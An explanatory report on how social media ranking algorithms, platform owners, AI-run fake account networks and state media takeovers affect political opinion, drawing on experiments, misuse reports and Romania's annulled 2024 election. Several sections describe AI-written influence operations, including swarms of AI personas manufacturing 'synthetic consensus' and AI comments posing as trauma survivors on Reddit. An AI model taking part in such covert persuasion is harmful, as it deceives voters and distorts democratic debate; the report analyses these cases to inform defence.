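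The weights a platform gives to likes, replies and other responses largely determine which kinds of post rank highest. Solomon Messing, a former Twitter employee, found 2023 documentation in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With those weights, an argument about immigration that a user is likely to reply to can rank above a friend's holiday photo that the user is more likely to like.

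| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply is worth 27 likes | Score if a reply is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 0.2% | 0.154 | 0.110 |
| Immigration argument | 3% | 1% | 0.300 | 0.080 |

Changing one number in a feed's ranking formula can give the feed a political slant that nobody chose, even if the formula doesn't mention politics. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site where each reader's clicks and "highlights" moved articles up the list for later readers. People with extreme views highlighted more. When the ranking rewarded highlights heavily and gave each political side its own list, people read more extreme articles. The study measured what people chose to read, not whether it changed their opinions.

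X now uses language-model technology both to rank posts and to label them. Its newer ranking model uses the design of Grok-1, an early version of xAI's language model, but it predicts a user's next action from past ones instead of predicting the next word. Musk says the ranking has been "purely AI" since November 2025, according to Social Media Today. In the September 2025 code, Grok could attach 13 labels to a post, including spam, low quality and a political leaning of left, right or neutral. An engineer's comment in the code describes the political label as a statistic that does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. They also found no definition of "spam" or "low quality", because Grok makes those judgments outside the published code. Meta is also working on merging language models with the systems that rank Facebook, Instagram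 and Threads, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

### What an owner can change in a day

The quickest way for a platform to change its feed ranking is to change the weights. X's September 2025 code contains 30 weights, all published as zero. The company sets the real values while the system is running and can give different values to different groups of users. Musk said in March 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours.

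An owner can also multiply the scores of chosen accounts. X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of users who paid for a blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. X had dropped that rule by 2025, although the ranking model still receives information about who has paid. The owner could also rewrite the instructions that tell a language model what counts as low quality, which would lower or remove some posts without changing the ranking formula. Retraining the ranking model takes longer, and the result is harder to steer because the model learns from what users do.

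Publishing the code reveals little of this. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the working system depends on a model, list or setting that X has not released, and outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published code. Musk promised in January 2026 to republish the code every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), but an employee could still raise a ranking weight without changing the published code.

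A biased feed is also harder to notice than a biased chatbot. Users noticed Grok's "white genocide" replies because they were bizarre. In a biased feed, every post comes from a real account and each user sees a different selection, so no one can tell from their own feed alone that the ranking has changed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best evidence on how a ranking algorithm affects opinion. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American X users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic one or the chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both turning the algorithm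 on and turning it off.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Algorithm switched on (pp) | Algorithm switched off (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

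Switching the algorithm off produced no changes distinguishable from zero. Switching it on did, but those estimates rest on the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, so they are imprecise. The effect on views of the Trump investigations could be as small as 0.8 percentage points or as large as 10.2.

Across all the questions about policy and current events, turning on the algorithm shifted opinion by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. If it were 30 points on a 0–100 scale, the shift would be 3.6 points, well below what an openly persuasive chatbot achieves in one conversation. But the feed shifted opinion without anyone having to start a conversation, while users were mostly reading about other things.

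The algorithm did not detectably change which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they rate their own party and the other one. The shift in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, though the sample was too small to be sure. This limits the effect's value in an election, since many of the people who moved already leaned that way.

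The share of conservative posts was modestly higher in the algorithmic feed (17.1%) than in the chronological one (14.6%), and liberal posts outnumbered them in both. The sources of posts changed more. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

### Why switching it off did not undo the shift

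The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Someone who sees an activist's posts in the algorithmic feed may follow that activist. After switching to the chronological feed, they still see the activist's posts, though they no longer see posts from accounts they don't follow. Most people in the experiment had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment began, so they already followed accounts they had found there.

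Data from a browser extension, which recorded what participants would have seen on both feeds whichever one they were using, support this. In the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher among people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm newly switched on than among those who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. Switching the algorithm off brought back posts from news organisations, but the share of conservative posts did not change significantly.

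The evidence for this mechanism is thinner than the evidence for the shift itself. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, and the 3.7 pp rise in following conservative accounts amounts to about ten people. A rise that small could not easily produce a 5.5 pp change in opinion unless people who already followed conservatives added more of them, or much of the change came directly from reading the recommended posts.

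The difference has two other possible explanations. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and keener on news, and may have reacted differently to the algorithm. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for those characteristics, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to control what one reads. Seven weeks may also be too short to reverse opinions formed over years, whichever accounts a person follows.

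### The Meta experiments

By contrast, the best-known earlier experiment detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which substantially changed the mix of political content they saw and reduced their engagement with the platforms. Other large trials on Meta's platforms reduced reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertisements, and also found no effect on attitudes.

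The two sets of results agree where they can be compared, since Meta's trial only switched the algorithm off, and doing that on X had no effect either. Experiments in which people deactivated Facebook offer a further test of whether followed accounts carry the influence, because deactivation removes those accounts too. In a 2018 experiment, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In 2020, deactivation lowered self-reported votes for Trump, although the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Both results fit this idea, but people who deactivate also lose contact with friends and gain free time, which could also have contributed.

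Differences between the platforms probably matter too. Nearly half the posts that people in the X experiment saw were political. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University told Science Media Centre Spain (*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026) that ranking by engagement amplifies whatever political stories are already prominent, which in America in 2023 were conservative. On that view, the same algorithm could push opinion left in another country or year.

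Whether the algorithm is switched on or off is the better-supported explanation, since it holds within a single experiment. But nobody has yet shown that switching an algorithm on changes opinions on Facebook or Instagram. This would be hard to test because so few people there have avoided the algorithm.

### Feeds re-ranked by content

Trials that favour some kinds of post over others are a closer guide to what a determined owner could achieve, because a company could do the same. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts hostile to the other party up or down in the X feeds of volunteers. After ten days, moving them down made people feel warmer towards the other party, and moving them up made people feel colder. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of moving them down was equivalent to 2.1 points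 on a 100-point scale.

In a longer trial, Stray and colleagues re-ranked the desktop feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election, using language models and other classifiers to pick out posts. One version favoured constructive posts and marked down insults and outrage, another added articles from reliable news organisations, and three more favoured other material that might bridge the political divide. Taken together, the five versions narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 points, or 0.027 standard deviations on the team's wider index of polarisation. They did not detectably change empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

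These effects are small, but according to the paper, polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year, so the trial undid roughly two and a half years' worth. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their reading. It also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so people who write posts had no reason to write them differently. If a platform made the change for everyone, journalists and politicians would notice which posts did well and adapt.

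For an owner, the effect on usage may be the most important result. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. A company could re-rank its feed for a social or political purpose without losing much business, so the profit motive would do little to prevent it. However, none of the versions was meant to help a candidate. Four were meant to reduce polarisation, and the one that added news articles was meant to increase knowledge of the news.

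### Following political creators

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment that is the nearest thing to a trial of partisan content. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Some creators posted mostly about politics, while others posted about food, fashion or humour and occasionally included a video on an issue such as climate change. Recommending the accounts only modestly changed what people watched, so the main results come from people who could also earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos.

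Around the election, the followers' policy views were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people who followed non-political creators. The gap had narrowed by January, but when participants could direct donations, liberal causes still had an advantage of about 10 percentage points. People who followed the political creators were also several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. Voter records and survey answers showed no effect on registration, turnout or protest.

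Part of the gap arose because the comparison group, people who followed non-political creators, became more conservative. They probably shifted because they spent more time on social media while right-leaning posts were becoming more common. But the donation result also held in comparison with people who received no encouragement.

The creators who rarely mentioned politics shifted policy views about as much as the political ones did, with far fewer political videos. Followers rated them as more trustworthy and informative. A platform's owner could rank creators like these higher, and a user would see more of, for example, a cook she liked, without any sign of a campaign. The researchers had to pay people up to $180 each to hold their attention, which a platform already has. However, participants watched 11 to 15 videos from each creator over four months, more than many users would watch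 from accounts that an algorithm had only recommended.

### What changed after Twitter and TikTok were sold

Twitter's feed already leaned right before Musk bought the company in October 2022. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found Twitter's first feed algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, and Twitter's own researchers later found that the feed amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. During the 2022 midterms, just before the main changes under Musk, the algorithm had a small effect on what people saw compared with whom they followed, according to *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025).

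By mid-2023 Musk's influence on the feed was easier to detect. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared real users' algorithmic and chronological feeds shortly before Twitter became X. The algorithm gave disproportionate visibility to Musk's account and to accounts he replied to or reposted. Right-leaning accounts also had an advantage, but it disappeared once the paper controlled for Musk's attention, verification and posting style. These results fit a deliberate boost, but they also fit ordinary engagement ranking, since Musk's replies would have drawn attention to anyone who received them. Paid verification made no difference to visibility, even though the code published that year multiplied paying users' scores, so the code was a poor guide to what people saw.

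During the 2024 presidential campaign, researchers set up their own accounts to audit the feed and found that the default feeds of new accounts leaned right (*Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, 2024). A new account has no history, so its owner's habits cannot explain the lean. But the audits of 2022, 2023 and 2024 used different methods, so comparing their results cannot show what the sale changed.

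TikTok's American business changed hands on 22 January 2026. Oracle holds 15%. Its co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of President Trump, and his family has also overhauled the broadcaster CBS. The Chinese company ByteDance keeps 19.9%, and users kept the same app, as Masnick, Bode and Gellis note in *Bytedance stories*. The new company controls moderation of American content and plans to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users* that ByteDance apparently still owns the underlying algorithm and licenses it, and that the licence might limit what the new owners can change.

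Within days, users accused TikTok's new owners of hiding videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and a fatal shooting in Minneapolis. KIOS's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) reports that eight academics checked more than 100,000 videos and found that views of every subject, including recipes and the Oscars, had dropped to almost zero after a data centre failed. They added that the company could have hidden a small number of posts without affecting the overall trend, and TikTok does not give researchers the access they would need to check. A spokesperson for the new company told Campaigns & Elections at about that time that retraining of the feed algorithm had not begun (*Democratic Media Strategists Confront a New Era for TikTok*), so the analysis cannot show what retraining did later. Any later study will also need a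 baseline from before the sale, because *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) cites evidence of a slant towards Republican content already in 2024.

### What could happen in weeks

A platform's owner could change what everyone sees within a day. The trials suggest that feelings about the other party can move within ten days and views on issues within seven weeks. They do not show what a sudden change in the last week of a campaign would do, because none of them measured opinion so soon after a change.

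Whether such a change could decide an election depends on how many voters use the platform. About 21% of American adults say they use X, according to Pew figures that Science Media Centre Spain cites. In the earlier example of a state with 5 million voters and a lead of 50,000, the same share would mean that about 525,000 of the leader's supporters use X. The challenger would need 25,000 of them to switch, or 1 in 21. That is more than the 1 in 25 that chatbots might win over among people who finish a paid conversation, and seven weeks of X's algorithm did not detectably change anyone's party. If the lead were only 5,000 votes, 1 in 210 would be enough, and none of these experiments is precise enough to rule that out.

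An owner has a better chance of changing which issues people care about. If all of X's users moved by the 4.7 percentage points that Gauthier and colleagues found, national opinion on priorities would move by about 1 point. That estimate is on the high side, because most users already have the algorithm on and the experiment covered only active users. But it leaves out the effect of journalists and politicians who use X and pass on what they see there.

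The effects of a new ranking that take longer to appear could be larger. Stray and colleagues report that users typically take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, and creators need time to learn what it rewards. Over those months, users follow accounts that the ranking shows them, and they keep following them after it changes. An owner who started early could therefore restore the old weights before an election and keep some of the gain. Taking over a platform is even slower. In April 2024, Congress passed the law that forced TikTok's sale, and the new owners took control 21 months later.

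## Automated accounts and false majorities

Almost anyone can open accounts on a platform, even though only its owner can change how it ranks posts. An influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, can use many fake accounts to make a view look more popular than it is. This can work without winning an argument, because people judge what others think from likes, follower counts and replies, and may adjust what they say or do to fit. Ranking systems may also spread posts that seem popular.

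### How far people follow a majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines matched a fourth. Everyone else in the room was working for him, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with it about 37% of the time, while people judging alone erred less than 1% of the time. If one other person gave the right answer, the students' errors fell by about three quarters. A false majority probably puts less pressure on social media readers, because they can stay silent, whereas Asch's students had to answer aloud, and because they usually see some replies from the other side.

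In an experiment on 101,281 comments on a news-sharing website, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) randomly gave some comments one extra up-vote. The next reader was 32% more likely to up-vote those comments, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. An extra down-vote had no such effect, because other users corrected it. The experiment measured how people rated comments, and they may not have changed their minds about the subject.

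Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) tested how large a minority must be to change a group's convention. Groups of 20 to 30 strangers earned money by agreeing on a name for a face in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' accomplices began to insist on another. The group tended to switch when accomplices made up about a quarter of it. Political opinions should be much harder to change, because people feel no loyalty to an invented name and the participants were paid to agree.

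People's beliefs about what others think can change their behaviour even when their own opinions stay the same. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) found that most of the young married men they surveyed in Riyadh supported women's right to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. Telling some of them the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23% to 32%. These men received true information about men like themselves, whereas fake accounts would have to create a false belief about people whom their readers may know in person.

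Strangers may also influence people less than friends do. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues tested a voting reminder on 61 million Facebook users. People who saw pictures of friends who had voted were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no reminder. The same reminder without the pictures had no effect.

In the earlier example of a state where one candidate leads by 50,000 votes, suppose that 2.5 million eligible people lean towards the challenger and 21% of them use X. If fake accounts raised turnout as much as the pictures of friends did, they would bring out about 2,000 extra voters. Months of exposure might have more effect than one reminder, but fake strangers would probably have less influence than real friends.

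Expecting a large crowd can even discourage supporters from joining it. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019) told some Hong Kong students how many of their fellow students planned to join a protest. Those who learned the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt they weren't needed.

### What AI agents add

In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency paid people to run fake American accounts on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that the cost and pace of human work limited such operations, and that AI could remove those limits. They note that the agency wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout may miss.

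A January 2026 article in *Science* defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memory. The accounts pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older bots mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them easy to spot. One operator could run a swarm of thousands of accounts that hold conversations and differ in tone, slang and posting times.

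Schroeder and colleagues worry most about "synthetic consensus", in which seemingly unrelated accounts in communities that seldom agree all take the same position. Agreement among a hundred accounts is good evidence that a conclusion deserves attention if the people behind them reached it independently, but if one operator runs them all, it shows only what that operator wants. Readers who can't tell the difference will give the view too much weight and may pass it on to people who never saw the accounts.

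The article is a warning and contains no experiment measuring a swarm's effect. Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional, and more likely where platforms reward engagement and do little to check who is posting. They also list forces that work against a swarm, such as people moving to smaller groups or relying more on verified news outlets. Platforms have mixed incentives because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue, but a platform that feels full of bots will lose users.

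### What AI companies have found in use

Many operations that use AI do not fit this definition. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the concept of AI swarms to African countries, distinguishes them from ordinary botnets, groups of invented personas, and campaigns in which people use AI to write their posts. In its most advanced category, the agents also change their own intermediate goals and divide the work among themselves.

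In an operation that Anthropic reported in 2025, a commercial provider of "influence as a service" used Claude to write for its accounts and to decide when they should comment, like or share. It ran 100 personas on Facebook and X, which interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, according to The Hacker News (2025). The operator aimed for a lasting presence rather than viral posts, and promoted moderate views on European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan affairs. None of the content went viral, according to AiNews, but virality would be a poor test of an operation meant to work slowly. The interactions with real accounts don't show that anyone's opinion changed.

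OpenAI's reports give more detail on engagement. They use the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform and does not spread, to 6. The first three operations below come from *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). The fourth row covers two groups of accounts from *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), and the last row comes from *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026).

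| Operation | Audience | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts, but some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian commentary on African politics | One page with about 3,000 followers, others with almost none, but articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Posts written for the Russian network Rybar | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High 3 |
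| Invented Americans complaining about data centres, and cartoons attacking US tariffs | Little or no visible engagement | 1 |
| A fake think tank that rated countries' "sovereignty" | Few views on most posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers on Telegram channels | Low 3 |

The Rybar case comes close to a controlled comparison. One prompt produced seven short posts, and six different X accounts published one each. The post from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while the post from an account with 827 followers got 57. AI made the posts easier to produce, but the accounts' existing audiences probably explain most of the difference in views, although the wording also varied a little.

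OpenAI banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user described operations that still relied on hundreds of staff, along with thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, but the campaign apparently went ahead. OpenAI found YouTube videos from it with single-digit views, and its most-viewed cartoon on the art website Pixiv had 108 views. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

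Little had changed since 2024, when OpenAI said that the first influence operations it had found had gained no significant traction with real people (Michigan Public, 2024). By then, AI was already helping such operations write more and make fewer mistakes.

However, AI companies are likely to catch careless operations. They can see what people ask their own models, but not what anyone does with a model running on a private computer. An operation that persuaded people without attracting attention might not appear in any report. OpenAI also needs data centres for its business, so it is not a neutral judge of campaigns against them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, and none of its influence cases involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The low engagement so far is therefore weak evidence about what better models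 could do.

### Posts and people in the 2026 midterms

UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) reports that Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, examined about 274,000 posts on six midterm races and judged that roughly one in nine showed signs of fake activity. Real users nevertheless accounted for 99.8% of views on X. If both figures described the same posts, the average fake post would have had about one sixtieth of the audience of a genuine one. This comparison is rough because the first figure also covers Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

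Fake accounts were more visible in replies. In the race for governor of Georgia, bots wrote a quarter of the replies to the two candidates' posts. Suppose 55% of the genuine replies to a candidate are hostile, 45% are friendly, and every bot is friendly. If bots write a quarter of all replies, 59% of the replies will look friendly. Changing the apparent majority under one post is far easier than reaching a whole electorate. But Georgia's bots attacked candidates of both parties, so some of their effect may have cancelled out. Cyabra found no evidence that they changed votes, and said that people ran some of the fake profiles.

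Posts reached many more people when accounts with large followings shared them. In October, a Russian operation known as Storm-1516 posted two fake videos, probably made with AI, accusing a Democratic Senate candidate, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Fifteen suspected bots shared the post, and about 12 hours later three such accounts on X shared one of the videos, which reached about 857,000 views within 24 hours. Domestic accounts also benefited from this kind of sharing. The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts posting AI-made supporters of President Trump, and Trump reposted content from at least one, according to The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026).

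View counts can also be misleading. Deschide.md's *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin*, citing Bloomberg, describes posts from another Russian campaign that gained tens of thousands of views in an hour and then almost none, which suggests that the viewers were bots. One video had 35,000 views, although the account that posted it had 35 followers.

Some networks may have more effect by silencing real people than by impersonating them. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told the Associated Press in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) that the Chinese network Spamouflage had "no chance" of tipping a real political conversation, because it was bad at posing as Americans. He thought it had been more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora. Asch's result suggests that one dissenter can break the pressure of a majority,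 so driving that dissenter away could do more than adding a hundred voices to the majority.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The best-known claim that AI accounts can persuade people without being detected comes from an experiment on Reddit. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The group said it had used 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over several months, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Some were written as if by a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

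People on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The public learned of the experiment in April 2025 because the researchers had told the forum's moderators, which suggests that ordinary users had not recognized the accounts as AI.

The result is weak evidence. The comparison with humans was not randomised, since people choose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. Members of this forum have asked to hear the other side, and a delta can mean a small concession. An invented trauma may also persuade because readers trust personal stories, and the experiment did not separate this effect from the quality of the argument. The researchers did not try to create a false majority, so their result bears on whether people can recognise AI accounts but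 not on conformity. *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university told 404 Media the results would not be published, so other researchers have had no published version to check.

The forum's rules banned AI-written comments, and nobody who replied had agreed to take part. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but told the moderators that the subject's importance justified it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Getting consent for such a study is difficult in practice, because a test of whether people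 notice AI accounts stops working once they know about it.

### Detection and proof of identity

Platforms usually find fake networks by looking for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. AI accounts that behave differently from one another are harder to find this way, and real activists can also post the same thing at the same time. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect an arms race in which detection makes operations more expensive but does not prevent them. Olejnik wrote in *Weaponising AI* (January 2026) that he knew of no state agency or platform that systematically identified large influence operations relying heavily on AI.

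Speed matters as much as accuracy in acting against these accounts. X had labelled the account behind the Storm-1516 videos as possibly hiding its location, but by the time it suspended that account and one of the large accounts, late the next day, one video had reached hundreds of thousands of views. Sources told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened before the midterms.

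Requiring proof that an account belongs to a person would make it much harder to run thousands of fake accounts. But millions of internet users have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents may also need anonymity to speak safely. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people prove that they are human without revealing their names. This would not stop a campaign from paying real people with large followings.

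### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the only country where a court has annulled a national election partly because of a social media campaign. Călin Georgescu, an anti-Western nationalist, averaged about 5% in polls before the November 2024 presidential election, according to OSW's *Romania* (2024). He declared no campaign spending. He came first in the first round on 24 November with 22.9%, ahead of the pro-EU candidate Elena Lasconi (19.2%) and the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu (19.1%), according to Neural Times.

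On 2 December the Constitutional Court declined to annul the result. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents alleging a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok and Telegram. Charter 97's *Romania's Constitutional Court Annuls Presidential Election Results* (2024) reports that the documents described 25,000 TikTok accounts that might have been promoting him. On 6 December, less than two days before the second round and while Romanians abroad were already voting, the Court unanimously annulled the election and ordered a new one.

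The Court held that the campaign had undermined voters' free choice and the candidates' equal chances, and it objected to undeclared campaign money. It did not estimate how many votes the accounts had changed. OSW, a Polish research institute, called the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful. Lasconi, who had qualified for the second round, accused the Court of trampling on democracy.

In April 2026 the Court's president said that the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had backed the Court's reasons for annulling the 2024 presidential election, according to Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026). But the commission's January 2025 report set out general conditions for annulling elections and did not judge the Romanian decision, as Marica reported at the time in *Venice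 Commission clarifies conditions for constitutional courts to cancel elections*.

Published evidence supports the claim that someone promoted Georgescu online in ways that broke the rules, but it is weaker on who directed the campaign. The Romanian news site Snoop reported in December 2024 that the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping him. That shows domestic money played a part, though it doesn't rule out Russian involvement. The documents did not show a swarm of AI agents, so the case is evidence about coordinated accounts and paid promotion in general.

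It is even harder to establish whether the campaign decided the result. Georgescu finished 3.8 points ahead of the third-placed candidate, so to be the reason he reached the second round, the campaign would have had to supply about one in six of his votes, or fewer if it took them from his rivals. That is possible for a little-known candidate. The experiments described earlier found larger effects where voters knew less, and fake activity may have helped put his videos in front of real viewers.

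Other explanations are plausible. Polls may have missed support he already had. Supporters of Diana Șoșoacă, another far-right candidate, backed him after the Court barred her in October, according to *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election* (Pieńkowski, 2024). A rise of 18 points in a few weeks is far larger than the shifts researchers have measured from feeds or creators, which suggests that several causes combined.

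The annulment did not bar Georgescu from standing again, but in March 2025 the electoral authorities rejected his new candidacy and the Court upheld their decision. In the first round of the rerun on 4 May, George Simion, a nationalist who had won 13.9% in November, took 41%. That was slightly more than he and Georgescu had won together in the annulled vote, so much of the support for a nationalist candidate seems to have been real. Anger at the annulment may have added to his total. Nicușor Dan, the pro-EU mayor of Bucharest, won the second round on 18 May with 53.6%.

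## Media takeovers, censorship and public acquiescence

Georgescu's promoters had to compete with everything else on Romanians' phones. A government that controls the broadcasters, or can order network companies to block a website, can remove much of that competition. Rulers have done this since mass media began, so researchers can measure how much political change followed and how quickly, which nobody can yet do for a captured chatbot.

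### When a station changes hands

Hills, distance from a transmitter and the dates of cable contracts determine which towns receive a station, and these factors mostly have little to do with politics. Economists can therefore compare towns that received a station with similar towns that did not. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) did this for German radio under the Weimar Republic and the Nazis. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2011) did it for NTV, the only national television channel in Russia independent of the government in 1999. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, studied the arrival of the conservative news channel on American cable networks. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, studied RTLM, a radio station that called for the killing of Tutsis during the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

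| Change | Source of comparison | Effect | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler's government takes control of German radio, January 1933 | Areas with better and worse reception | Radio had been slowing the growth of the Nazi vote and now increased it | Five weeks |
| NTV covers Russia's parliamentary election, December 1999 | Areas with and without its signal | 8.9 pp fewer votes for the government party, 6.3 pp more for major opposition parties | One campaign of a few months |
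| Fox News spreads across the United States, 1996–2000 | 9,256 towns with and without the channel | 0.4 to 0.7 pp more votes for the Republican presidential candidate | Up to four years |
| RTLM broadcasts in Rwanda, 1993–94 | Villages with more and less radio coverage | About 10% of participation in the genocide | One year from first broadcast to the end of the killing |

Germany is the fastest case. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government broadcast pro-government political news on the radio, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could hear it. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the last competitive election followed on 5 March. He didn't have to build or buy radio stations, because his predecessors had put them under central state control in 1932.

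The Nazi vote rose from 33% in November 1932 to 44% in March 1933, but radio was only one of the causes. In the weeks before the March election, the police arrested thousands of Communists and stormtroopers attacked opponents. The estimate for radio comes from comparing areas with better and worse reception, so it excludes any effect the terror had across the whole country. Even with both radio and terror, the party fell short of a majority. Hitler was already chancellor when he gained control of radio, which helped him extend the power that President Hindenburg and his circle had given him.

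In Russia, the government's party, Unity, was only a few months old when it won 23% of the vote. If NTV, a channel critical of the government, reduced Unity's share by 8.9 percentage points, the party would have won about 32% without it. An effect this large fits the chatbot and campaign experiments, in which voters' views changed more when they knew little about a candidate. It also shows roughly how much the government could gain by silencing the channel. Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, took over NTV in April 2001.

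The Fox News effect was much smaller, but DellaVigna and Kaplan think it probably decided the 2000 presidential election. They estimate that the channel gained the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide, and George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. As a check, they found that the towns that had Fox News by 2000 had not already been turning Republican between 1988 and 1996, before the channel existed. The result is somewhat sensitive to method, since an earlier draft of the paper found no effect.

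How large an effect 200,000 votes represents depends on how the audience is counted. If it includes everyone who remembered watching in the previous week, Fox News won over 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers. If it includes only people whose diaries recorded at least half an hour of continuous viewing, the figure is 11% to 28%. The lower range is close to the 1 in 25 that earlier calculations assumed for a chatbot conversation. But the Fox News effect had not faded by 2004, possibly because viewers could keep watching, while the effects of single conversations shrink within a month.

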